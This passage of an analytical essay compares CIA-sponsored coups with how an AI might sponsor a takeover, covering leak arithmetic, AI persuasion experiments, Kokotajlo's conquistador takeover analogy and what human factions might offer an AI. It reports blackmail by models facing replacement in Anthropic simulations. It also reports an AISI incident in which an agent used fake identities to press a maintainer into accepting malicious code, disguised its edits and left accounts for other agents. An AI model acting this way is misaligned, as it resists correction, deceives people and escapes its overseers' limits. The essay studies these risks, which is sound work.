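Sponsors helped others take power in order to get a government that would cooperate with them. O'Rourke studied the ten years after each attempt. Governments that took power with covert American help were no less likely than governments Washington had left alone to get into a militarised dispute with the United States (a threat, display or use of force). They were also no more likely to vote with it at the United Nations, adopt a similar foreign policy or increase trade with it. Governments that survived an attempt to overthrow them were considerably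 more likely to get into such a dispute, and they moved further away from American preferences.

Alexander Downes and O'Rourke reached a similar conclusion in a 2016 article, *You Can't Always Get What You Want*. According to The Diplomat's summary, these operations rarely improved relations with the United States and often caused more conflict later. Downes and O'Rourke argue that an imposed leader has to satisfy both his patron and his own people, who want different things. If he favours the patron, his opponents call him a puppet and may take up arms. About half of the governments that came to power through a covert American operation later fell to violence. If he favours his own people, the patron gains little. He also inherits his predecessor's neighbours, economy and enemies, which may push him towards the same policies.

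Countries that the United States targeted were more likely to suffer a civil war or a mass killing afterwards. Preble (2019), in *Covert Wars, To What End?*, notes that 44 of the 64 covert operations supported authoritarian forces and at least six tried to replace a liberal democracy with an authoritarian regime.

It is hard to know how much of this the operations caused. Washington did not choose its targets at random, and a country with a weak government and an angry army may be heading for civil war anyway. Some of the surviving governments' hostility must also have predated the operations, since it was the reason for trying to remove them. Jordan objects that disputes and civil wars are a poor measure of whether the new government's preferences changed. She adds that in Eastern Europe, officials sometimes wanted only to make Soviet control more expensive, so an operation that O'Rourke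 counts as a failure may have partly achieved its purpose.

A coup's results should be compared with what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. The Diplomat gives the example of Iran, where the United States had a friendly government for 26 years and then a very hostile one. If the communists would otherwise have taken over in the 1950s, which the CIA's analysts thought possible, Eisenhower may have made a good decision from Washington's point of view. It seems safe to say that installing a government did not reliably make it a friend. The evidence that a failed attempt makes matters worse is stronger, because a leader who has survived a plot has reason to distrust the people behind it.

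### How the sponsor's part came out

According to O'Rourke, most of the American operations did not stay covert. Her list overstates the chance of exposure by an unknown amount, because it can't include operations that have stayed completely secret. Scholars missed many of the listed operations for decades.

A rival that detects a coup's sponsor may have its own reasons not to expose it. In *Secret Wars*, which Preble reviews alongside O'Rourke's book, the political scientist Austin Carson argues that the governments on both sides of a covert war usually know who is involved and are mainly hiding it from the public. During the Korean War, Stalin ordered Soviet pilots to speak only memorised Chinese phrases over the radio, but the pilots forgot the phrases in their first real fight. American officials knew the pilots were Russian but kept quiet because they feared the American public would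 demand a wider war.

The table gives one case for each of the main ways in which a sponsor's part has come out.

| How it came out | Case | What happened | In time to stop the operation? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A recruited officer reported to his own side | Syria, 1957 | Officers whom the CIA had approached told Syrian intelligence, and Syria expelled three American diplomats | Yes |
| The target captured a participant | Indonesia, 1958 | Indonesian forces shot down and captured an American pilot who was bombing for a regional rebellion | Partly: Washington dropped the rebels |
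| The target penetrated the network | Iraq, 1996 | Saddam Hussein's security services infiltrated an exile group that the CIA was backing and arrested its contacts in the army | Yes |
| A legislature investigated | Chile, 1970 | The Church Committee described the CIA's dealings with the men who planned to kidnap General Schneider | No, five years late |
| The sponsor opened its archives | Iran, 1953 | The CIA released an internal history in which it acknowledged its role | No, sixty years late |

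The CIA's need to recruit officers exposed its plot in Syria. Some of the officers it paid took the money to Abdel Hamid Sarraj, the head of military intelligence, and named the Americans who had given it to them, so he learned of the plot without breaking a code or following anyone. A sponsor can't easily tell a disloyal officer from a loyal one who is pretending.

The pilot in Indonesia, Allen Pope, was carrying papers that identified him. Less than three weeks earlier, Eisenhower had said that any Americans with the rebels were soldiers of fortune, and Pope's capture made that claim very hard to maintain. Pope was supporting a rebellion rather than a coup, but a captured foreigner would be just as damaging to a coup. A captured local proxy can usually reveal less, and an unwitting one cannot name the sponsor.

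A penetrated network can be worse than a betrayed one because the sponsor may go on using it. The Austrian, a magazine of the Mises Institute, quotes O'Rourke on a case from October 1945, when Soviet counterintelligence captured Latvian infiltrators with British codebooks and radios and forced them to collaborate. In Iraq half a century later, an exile group called the Iraqi National Accord recruited serving officers for a coup. Saddam's security services arrested scores of people in June 1996 and executed many of them.

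Journalists prompted the Senate's inquiry into Chile. In 1972 the columnist Jack Anderson published memos about contacts between the CIA and ITT, an American telephone company that had property in Chile and wanted to stop Allende. A Senate subcommittee under Frank Church began investigating in 1973, before the coup. The larger Church Committee followed in 1975, after *The New York Times* had revealed that the CIA was spying on Americans. The archives mostly confirmed what people already suspected and added detail. Iranians, for example, had heard that the CIA helped overthrow Mosaddeq before the agency released documents confirming it in 2013.

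A sponsor's role can be hard to establish even after a plot fails. On the day of Montenegro's parliamentary election in October 2016, the authorities said they had arrested a group of Serbian citizens who were planning to attack the parliament. Prosecutors said that the plotters had meant to kill Prime Minister Milo Đukanović and keep the country out of NATO, and that two Russian military intelligence officers had directed them from Serbia. Russia denied it. In May 2019 a court convicted the two Russians in their absence, along with two leaders of Montenegro's pro-Russian opposition and several others. An appeals court threw out the verdict in February 2021 and ordered a new trial, which ended in July 2024 with the acquittal of all the defendants, including one of the opposition leaders, who by then was speaker of parliament.

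The acquittals do not prove that there was no Russian plot, but Montenegro is not an established case of one. Governments sometimes invent conspiracies, so a real sponsor's denial can sound like an innocent party's.

People may also suspect a sponsor without any leak. *Cover Stories* (Joseph and Malis, 2025) points out that when a government was known to want a change, people do not rely only on direct evidence to decide whether it was responsible. Joseph and Malis argue that governments sometimes take open measures to make the secret ones easier to deny, presumably because open pressure gives people another explanation for the result. Washington's public hostility to Allende may have worked this way, though it also made the United States the obvious suspect.

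### Exposure before and after the coup

Exposure before a coup helps the target only if the target can act on it. Sarraj and Saddam could arrest the officers involved. In Iran, a leak defeated the attempt of 15 August, but Zahedi and several others remained free, and the government fell four days later. Árbenz's government in Guatemala published the plot against him in January 1954 but still fell five months later.

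The invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961 was another badly kept secret. The Diplomat cites a *New York Times* headline from before the landing about the secret base in Guatemala where the United States was helping to train Castro's enemies. Kennedy complained that Castro did not need spies because "all he has to do is read the newspaper". He went ahead even though Castro could use the warning, which shows that public exposure does not force a sponsor to stop.

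Exposing a sponsored coup can embarrass the sponsor, give the new ruler's opponents an argument against him, and make the next operation harder to approve, but it cannot restore the old government. When American investigators traced the murder of Letelier to Pinochet's secret police, Pinochet stayed in power. The Church Committee's findings had more effect on the American government than on the Chilean one. In February 1976 President Ford banned assassinations by executive order, partly to discourage Congress from passing stricter laws.

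### The arithmetic of a leak

Suppose that n people know who the sponsor is, and that each of them leaks with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that nobody leaks is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one person does is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 50 people know the secret and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 per cent. With ten people the risk is 18 per cent, and with a hundred it is 87 per cent. To keep it below 10 per cent at the same reliability, the sponsor could tell at most five people.

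The probability p also depends on how long people have to keep the secret. If each of fifty people has a 0.4 per cent chance of leaking in any month, the chance that at least one of them leaks is 18 per cent after one month and 63 per cent after five. This gives some support to Wilber's complaint that delay ruined the first attempt in Iran.

The formula can overstate a sponsor's risk for two reasons. First, people do not leak independently. If they tend to lose their nerve at the same time, for instance when the police make an arrest, leaks are concentrated in fewer plots, so the chance of at least one leak is lower for the same average p. Second, a leak endangers the sponsor only if it reaches someone who believes it and can act on it. Árbenz's government learned of the plot against it but could not stop it. If only a quarter of leaks reach such a person, the effective p falls from 0.02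 to 0.005, and the risk with fifty people falls from 64 to 22 per cent.

Nobody knows the value of p, and n, the number of people who knew, is also uncertain in most cases. The formula is therefore better for comparing plans than for predicting whether a particular one will leak. It also shows why a sponsor would want unwitting proxies, who don't add to n.

### What investors knew

Share prices provide evidence that secrets about coups leaked even when no newspaper printed them. *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information* (Dube, Kaplan and Naidu, 2011) examined how share prices moved when officials secretly approved a coup. It covered cases in which the CIA had tried to change a government, the planning documents had since become public, and that government had expropriated property from a publicly traded company. Iran, Guatemala, Congo, Cuba and Chile met these criteria. A successful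 coup was likely to get the companies their property back, so anyone who knew of one in advance had a reason to buy their shares.

From the declassified documents the three economists took 22 dates on which a leader or the head of an intelligence agency approved or cancelled an operation, or on which officials allocated at least $1 million to one. They included the secret killing of Patrice Lumumba, the Congolese prime minister, which the public did not learn about for almost a month. Then they estimated each company's abnormal return, meaning the part of its share price movement that general market movements did not explain. In simplified form, the model for one company on one day is

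return = return predicted from the market + γ × E + error

For the four days starting with an approval, E is the value of the expropriated property as a share of the company's market value. It takes a minus sign for cancellations and is zero on other days. The four-day effect on a company that had lost everything is 4γ, or 9.4 per cent, with a standard error of 2.7. After sixteen days the effect was over 13 per cent.

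The average company had lost property worth 18 per cent of its value, so the typical gain was about 1.6 per cent over four days. United Fruit had lost property worth 15 per cent of its value and gained about 2.4 per cent after one approval of the operation in Guatemala.

Dube and colleagues tested whether something else could explain the gains. The effect disappeared when they moved the dates forwards or backwards by up to forty days, and they found no effect for similar companies in the same industries. When they dropped every day on which *The New York Times* had mentioned both the country and its leader, the estimate rose to 12.5 per cent. The most convincing evidence comes from operations that officials later cancelled. Shares rose when officials approved these operations too, although no coup followed. Within four days of a cancellation, shares in a company that had lost everything fell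 by nearly 12 per cent. It is difficult to see how public news could have caused these changes.

The four-day effect was about 23 per cent for Congo, 17 for Guatemala and 7 for Iran. In Chile it was small and statistically insignificant, even though the sample included ITT, which had a former director of the CIA on its board. There was no effect in Cuba, perhaps because investors already expected an invasion or doubted it would work. In Iran, three approvals came within about three weeks in 1953, and when the economists allowed for a general rise around those dates, the effect fell by half and was no longer statistically significant.

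With only 22 events in five countries, the average return depends on a few large movements. Still, the return was above the company's normal median in 18 of the 22 cases, and the probability of that happening by chance is below half a per cent. Dube and colleagues could not find out who was trading. The companies were in touch with the CIA, and ITT had offered it $1 million to stop Allende, so the traders may not have needed a disloyal official to tip them off.

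These leaks did not expose the operations. Mosaddeq's agents could have seen Anglo-Iranian's share price in any financial newspaper, but a rise of 2 or 3 per cent would have looked like ordinary trading unless they already knew when Churchill had approved the coup. The economists could recognise the pattern because they had since learned the dates from the documents.

### What congressional oversight changed

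Legislators have to know about covert action to supervise it, which adds to the number of people who could leak it. Nedal and Schramm (2025), in *Tip-toeing through the Tulips with Congress*, argue that this risk of leaks was a large part of how Congress restrained presidents. Congress hardly restrained them in the first two decades of the Cold War. Senator Mike Mansfield spent years proposing a joint committee on intelligence, but his colleagues voted it down 59 to 27. Members of the subcommittees responsible for the CIA often preferred not to ask what it was doing.

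Nedal and Schramm measured congressional attention to intelligence oversight using about 1.8 million floor speeches from 1945 to 1991. They picked out the speeches that mentioned the CIA or intelligence, sorted these by topic with a statistical model, and calculated the share of all speeches each year that were about overseeing intelligence. They compared this share with the years in which the United States began new covert operations to change a government, using data from Downes and O'Rourke. When attention was high (the 90th percentile), the estimated probability of a new operation against a given country was less than a third of what it was when attention was low (the 10th percentile).

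The number of new covert operations started falling in the late 1960s, before the post-scandal reforms that are usually credited with the decline in the 1970s. One of those reforms, the Hughes-Ryan Amendment of 1974, required the president to report covert operations to six congressional committees. The number of new operations rose again under Reagan, while many of the rules still applied. Whether the opposing party controlled Congress also made no clear difference. Nedal and Schramm conclude that rules mattered mostly when members of Congress were paying attention.

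Their statistics cannot establish causation, as they acknowledge. Vietnam, Watergate and better relations with Moscow could have made Congress more curious and presidents more cautious at the same time. Officials' private statements are stronger evidence. In June 1973 Harry Shlaudeman, a senior State Department official, warned that the risk of exposing American help to Allende's opponents lay mainly in Washington, not Chile. In August the 40 Committee renewed the funding but did not extend it to new groups or make firmer commitments to the coup plotters.

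In 1975 the Ford administration wanted to help two factions in Angola's civil war against a third that the Soviet Union supported. William Colby, the CIA's director, preferred to send the factions money and let them buy their own weapons, to "keep Congress off our backs". When Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, said they would have won in 1960, Colby agreed and blamed having to "tip-toe through the tulips with Congress". He feared a leak more than a ban from Congress. By the leak formula, if fifty officials know a secret and fifty members of Congress and staff also learn it, the risk of a leak rises from 64 to 87 per cent, assuming the people in Congress are as discreet as the officials.

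Oversight also changed who carried out covert action. The Ford administration relied more on Israel, South Africa, Belgium and France in Angola. After Congress cut off the money, according to The Diplomat, Washington looked to Iran and other countries for support, and the CIA hired hundreds of French and Portuguese mercenaries. In the 1980s, when Congress banned aid to the rebels in Nicaragua, some of Reagan's officials kept funding them illegally, which led to the Iran-Contra scandal. Mindy Haas, who co-wrote the Diplomat article, finds in her own research that when leaders get around such restrictions, more violent forms of covert action may follow.

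## What an AI has to work with: persuasion, money and recruitment

CIA officers in Tehran, Guatemala City and Santiago used persuasion, fear and money, and they relied on local people who already wanted the government gone. An AI in the sponsor's place would have to do much the same. Researchers have measured how well AI systems persuade people and have run simulations in which models resorted to blackmail. A few AI agents have also tried to deceive or hire real people. The evidence on persuasion is by far the best, but nearly all of it comes from people who were paid to chat about politics for a few minutes and had nothing at stake.

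### Against debate champions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 paid online participants held 18,978 text conversations. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. In the first three experiments, each participant rated a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader, typically for about 15 minutes, and rated the statement again. The persuader was either a person or one of several leading AI models, and the participants did not know which. From the change in these ratings, the researchers subtracted the change in a control group, which had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

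The AI models moved opinion by about 13 points. No group of people matched them.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) | Lead of the AI models (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
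| 56 elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research, on issues they chose | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent eight more hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They learned to write longer messages with more facts but gained only one point, which could be chance.

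Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. It answered in under a second with an average of 294 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at a human pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 at human speed, and the number of claims predicted how far opinions moved. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Participants whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to feel that the partner had lied.

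An AI talking at human speed, as on the telephone, might therefore have no advantage over a very good human advocate, although Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text. It would still be as good as a coached debate champion, and it could hold thousands of conversations at once. By comparison, the CIA's Santiago station had two agents in the Chilean armed forces when Nixon ordered it to find a general.

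*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled older studies and found practically no average difference in persuasiveness between language models and people. The results varied a good deal with the model, the subject and the way the conversation was set up, so the average is a poor guide to what the newest models can do in a long conversation.

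*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the best study of what makes a model persuasive. It covered 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. A conversation with a model moved people 41 to 52 per cent more than a short persuasive message from the same model. Telling the model about the person it was talking to added less than half a point on average. This is mildly reassuring, because a large file on somebody may not make that person much easier to persuade. Less reassuringly, extra training for persuasion raised the effect of one small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as a much larger commercial model. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

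### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026 the researchers again questioned 2,782 participants from the contest with the debaters, usually about ten months after the conversation. Among these people the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The 2025 study had found that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained after one month, so most of the loss probably comes in the first few weeks.

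The operation in Guatemala took about ten months from the decision in Washington to the fall of Árbenz. On these figures, an officer whom an AI persuaded at the start of such an operation would have lost about 85 per cent of his shift in opinion by the end. The CIA's office in Guatemala City noticed a similar effect with the rebel radio station, whose broadcasts caused excitement that soon wore off. A patient sponsor would talk to the officer again, and many people already talk to chatbots every day. The experiments do not show whether repeated conversations keep an opinion in place.

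Suspicion also weakens AI persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some of their 3,208 American participants a short warning before a conversation with an AI that tried to change their views. They told them that people can instruct language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side. The warning cut the change in opinion by about 48 per cent. In one of the two experiments, also telling some participants which way the AI would argue made no significant difference. Participants' trust in AI in general did not fall significantly. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

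A warning that only halves the effect would not make a faction immune to an AI that it knew was trying to influence it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite work in which labelling messages as written by AI did not make them less persuasive. Together, the two findings suggest that people react less to learning that a message comes from a machine than to learning that it is meant to influence them. If that is right, an AI sponsor would have more reason to hide its aims than to hide that it is an AI.

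### From opinions to acts

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus. Participants could donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

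In another study, five of the same researchers tried to get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing meant giving a name and email address on a separate website. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

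More surprisingly, there was almost no correlation between how much a version of the AI changed people's opinions and how many signatures it collected. Packing the conversation with facts was the best way to change opinions and the worst way to get signatures. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not support the cause, but it got signatures mainly from people who already did.

The sponsor of a coup looks for people who already oppose the government. Neither Zahedi in Iran nor Viaux in Chile needed persuading. An AI that could turn sympathisers into participants would be doing work closer to the CIA's than an AI that won arguments about housing policy.

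But persuading someone to join a coup is much harder than persuading them to sign a petition. Signing takes a minute and brings some junk mail, while a conspirator risks prison or death. The officer in the earlier worked example would join a coup only if he thought it had more than a 75 per cent chance of succeeding. Suppose, generously, that a conversation with an AI could raise his estimate by 13 points, as much as the models moved opinions on policy. An officer who began at 65 per cent would reach 78 and join, but one who began at 50 would reach only 63 and would not. If the effect then faded as it did in the experiments, the first officer's estimate would fall to about 67 per cent after ten months and he would drop out.

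Even this assumes that estimates of a coup's chances are as easy to change as opinions, which the experiments did not measure. The officers Singh interviewed mostly wanted to know which side would win. That depended on what the other officers would do, which is hard to convey in a private conversation. An AI might persuade fifty officers separately without any of them knowing that the others had been persuaded.

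The hardest step may be getting people to engage at all. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect this is the main obstacle, and the eight approaches in the petition study differed little in how many signatures they produced. The survey companies had paid their participants to chat. When the CIA sent a popular former colleague to sound out Guatemala's officers, they were happy to see him but would not discuss politics.

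### Blackmail in a simulation

Sponsors also used threats, and so have AI models. The programmer Simon Willison describes a fictional test scenario in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 was about to be replaced and an engineer was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

For *Agentic misalignment*, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in similar scenarios, including one with a fictional executive. Models that would normally refuse harmful requests sometimes chose blackmail or leaked secrets to a competitor. They acknowledged the ethical objections in their reasoning and went ahead anyway. Claude Opus 4 had the highest blackmail rate in a chart of five popular models, at 96 per cent, and headlines such as Nolan's (2025) *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* used that figure.

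The rate is for one model in one scenario, and the scenarios were extreme. Anthropic found the behaviour in models from every developer, but only in some cases, when it was the only way for the model to avoid replacement or reach its goal. The researchers also wrote the secret into the story.

The models' demands were also unusual, because the victim could mostly comply by leaving things as they were. A coup requires people to do something dangerous, often over several months. In principle, blackmail gives a sponsor a stronger hold over a proxy than money does, because the proxy loses more if he disobeys. But it also gives him a strong reason to want the sponsor caught. The CIA's anonymous threats in Guatemala achieved little.

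### Fake identities and a real maintainer

A case from July 2026 involved real people. AISI ran a cyber security challenge 122 times with seven models to test whether AI agents could solve it. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents went beyond the test in 10 of these runs and took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, but most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent.

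In that effort the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It looked up the project's maintainers, who check proposed changes and decide whether to accept them. It then created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It also sent messages and files to other people, hoping that they or their AI coding tools would run the code.

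The maintainer refused. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but thought several cases came close to causing it because the outcome depended on somebody being alert.

AISI is cautious about what the incident means. It had helped cause the incident by giving the agents open internet access and switching off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI can't yet tell when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it thought it was in a fictional test. The agent was trying to finish the task it had been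 given and had no wider plan that AISI could identify.

For the comparison with a sponsor, it matters most that nobody told the agent to deceive anyone, and that it turned to people when it could not get through by technical means. It picked out a person with the power to let it in, as the CIA did when it visited a single colonel in Guatemala City. It failed because the maintainer could read the code, much as rumours failed on Lieutenant Silva Girón at Gualán because he could count the rebels in front of him. Someone who can check a claim is hard to bluff, however many invented people repeat it. Most officers in the middle of a coup cannot check very much, so they are easier targets than a careful programmer.

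One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse the accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used those accounts. The CIA had to fly officers into Chile under false identities to keep its work there going, but these agents continued an earlier agent's work without any human arranging it.

### Hiring people for errands

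An AI that cannot persuade or frighten people might pay them. On 1 February 2026 Alexander Liteplo, a software engineer, and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a website where AI agents hire people to do physical tasks. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* reports that people list their skills and hourly rates and are paid in cryptocurrency when they finish a job. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* says the whole site was probably a joke, and describes an early advertisement that offered $100 to hold up a sign in a crowded place saying that an AI had paid for it.

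Claims about its size differ. Liteplo said it had 10,000 users within 48 hours. Landes, in *Rent-a-Human*, a short article for the website Gadget Review, reports that the company later claimed more than 70,000 people, but that researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. Landes puts the number of AI agents at 70, which would mean about a thousand people for every agent if the company's figure is also right.

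The best check is a reporter's own attempt to find work. Judging by the title of Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter looked for two days and earned nothing. Landes mentions a $40 parcel-collection job that attracted 30 applicants and still did not get done. Many people seem to have been willing to work for an AI, at least out of curiosity or for quick money, but there seems to have been little real work, and not much of it was completed.

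The company has since found investors. It told Y Combinator, which funds young companies, that it now collects data for AI and robotics firms and runs experiments such as a laundromat managed by an AI. It says the experiments help it learn how agents hire workers, spend money and recover from failures. This is the company's own account, and it has an interest in sounding established.

An agent on such a site presumably spends its owner's money, so the owner resembles a sponsor more than the agent does. The agent could also raise money. At the rate in the Save the Children experiment, a million conversations would bring in an extra £213,000, but the people in that experiment were giving a famous charity part of a bonus that the researchers had just handed them. The CIA began the operation in Iran with $1 million in 1953 dollars.

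Sponsored coups included simple errands, such as the stickers that students put up in Guatemala. People hired through a website could do similar work without knowing its purpose. Senior plotters asked for much more from their sponsors. Viaux wanted weapons and life insurance from the CIA because he thought he might be shot at. People who take that kind of risk need to believe that their sponsor will still be there afterwards and will keep its promises, and being paid to hold up a sign doesn't give them reason to believe that.

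### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

The CIA made use of Iranians' existing loyalty to the Shah. Some people are already loyal to AI systems. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, replaced its model GPT-4o with GPT-5. Many users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology (quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*).

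*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) is a study of 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27 per cent expressed a personal attachment to GPT-4o, for example as a friend or companion, and about 13 per cent were about work that depended on it. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a protest hashtag are likely to be more upset than those who do not.

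OpenAI retired GPT-4o again on 13 February 2026, and this time it did not give way to protests. OpenAI (2026) said it had brought the model back because some paying users needed more time to move their projects and preferred its style of conversation. By the time of the second retirement, only 0.1 per cent of users chose it on any given day, or 100,000 in every 100 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). The #keep4o movement, which had formed to campaign for the model, accused the company of a "calculated breach of trust" in its *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026). Some users tried to build their own versions, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's Fortune article *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (2026).

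Why people joined the campaign is in dispute. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of how successive GPT models respond to users, treats the protest as grief over a lost attachment. It cites a researcher's warning that a model good at forming emotional bonds can lead its users to oppose its retirement, which would make the attachment itself a safety problem. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, found more mixed motives in 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent mentioned trust or a relationship with it, 29 per cent users' rights, and 28 per cent the lack of an equivalent replacement, though a post could count under two headings. The exact shares are uncertain because Wu used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts, but many of the protesters seem to have been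 annoyed at losing a product they used rather than devoted to the model.

The campaign was a faction in the loose sense that its members had an aim of their own, which would also have benefited a particular AI, and some means of pursuing it. But Lai and Wu studied what users posted in public, which cannot show whether GPT-4o encouraged them, and nothing in their findings suggests that it organised them. As far as is known, the protesters had nobody inside OpenAI, and Wu reports that a member of its technical staff posted disparaging remarks about the model or the campaign. Posting and signing petitions involve little effort or risk, so the campaign does not show whether such people would knowingly take real risks for an AI.

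### What only a state could offer

Proxies often needed more from a sponsor than arguments and money. In Tehran the CIA could hide Zahedi where Mosaddeq's police could not easily go. In Chile the CIA reached the generals through the embassy's army attaché, who had an ordinary reason to know them. Before and after a coup, Washington could also promise to recognise, arm and fund a new government.

These advantages depended on being a state. An AI with enough money might pay someone to rent a flat, but it could not give the flat diplomatic immunity. It also could not offer a seat among other governments to a general who feared isolation after his coup, unless he believed that the AI spoke for a country.

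An AI's disadvantage in local knowledge may be smaller than it looks, because the CIA sometimes had very little, as in Guatemala. An AI can search public records quickly, as the agent did with the software maintainers, but people seldom write down which colonel the others will follow.

In the table, "Empty" marks a resource for which neither the experiments nor the incidents provide an example.

| Resource | What state sponsors had | What AI systems have shown |
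| --- | --- | --- |
| Persuasion | Radio stations, planted articles, a series of visitors to the Shah | Better than debate champions in text conversations, with most of the effect gone after ten months |
| Pressure | Threats to cut off aid, the fear of American marines | Blackmail in simulations; a failed attempt to press a real software maintainer |
| Money | $1 million for Iran, about $3 million for Guatemala | Offers of small payments for errands, probably with the owners' money |
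| Local supporters | Royalist officers, exiles, opposition parties | Users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o, with no sign that it directed them |
| Local knowledge | Good in Iran, very poor in Guatemala | Research on the maintainers of one software project |
| Arms | Rifles and aircraft for Castillo Armas, submachine guns in Chile | Empty |
| Embassies | Attachés, secure communications, a reason to meet officers | Empty |
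| Recognition | Promises of support and aid to a new government | Empty |
| Refuge | Hiding places for Zahedi and his fellow plotters | Empty |

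## Whether human factions would serve an AI sponsor

Zahedi in Iran and Castillo Armas in Guatemala accepted foreign help because they cared more about removing the government than about who helped them. An AI sponsor would need people who would accept its help for the same reason. No faction is known to have tried to take power with an AI sponsor, so both sides of the argument combine evidence about human conquerors and plotters with guesses about how people would deal with a machine.

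### The conquistadors' local allies

Kokotajlo (2020) argued in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* that a small force can quickly conquer a huge region if it finds allies there. He was responding to the view that an AI could take over the world only if it were stronger than everyone else combined.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, over 200,000 of them in its capital, Tenochtitlán. Cortés took the emperor hostage and ruled the city through him until an uprising drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses. They took shelter in Tlaxcala, a city whose people were already thinking of rebelling against the Aztecs, and started a general revolt. For the final assault in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so at least 98%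 of his soldiers were from Mexico.

Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured the emperor at a meeting and gave orders through him for months. He then killed the emperor and allied with some Inca generals. Kokotajlo's third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who by 1513 had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. None of the three had overwhelming weapons. Kokotajlo thinks they won because their technology was somewhat better and because they had more experience dealing with strangers than their opponents did. They knew, for example, when they could get away with breaking their word.

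Kokotajlo concludes that an AI might need only a similar advantage. He imagines a war between people and other people who have AI advisers, after which the advisers somehow become the real rulers and use the humans who obey them to put down those who do not. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". Each victory brings allies for the next battle, and rivals may join without a fight. Singh describes coups in a similar way, with officers joining whichever side they expect the other officers to join.

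The history is evidence, although Kokotajlo is not a historian and summarised the three stories from Wikipedia. The step from Cortés to an AI is an argument by analogy, and the analogy is weak for sponsors because the conquistadors came in person, armed, and held two emperors prisoner. Kokotajlo notes that Cortés and Pizarro may have got their first audiences only because they claimed to speak for a great state. The conquistadors' skill also came from practice, since the Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands and Pizarro could learn from Cortés. No AI would have practised taking over the world, and the suggestion that intelligence could make up for this is only a guess.

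### Disease and disorder

Matthew Barnett and other readers objected that Kokotajlo had underrated disease. Smallpox spread through Mexico before the final assault, and the Incas had a plague and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo at first accepted the caveat that such conquests are possible at least "in times of chaos & disruption". He withdrew the caveat after reading three history books, but did not explain in the essay what had changed his mind.

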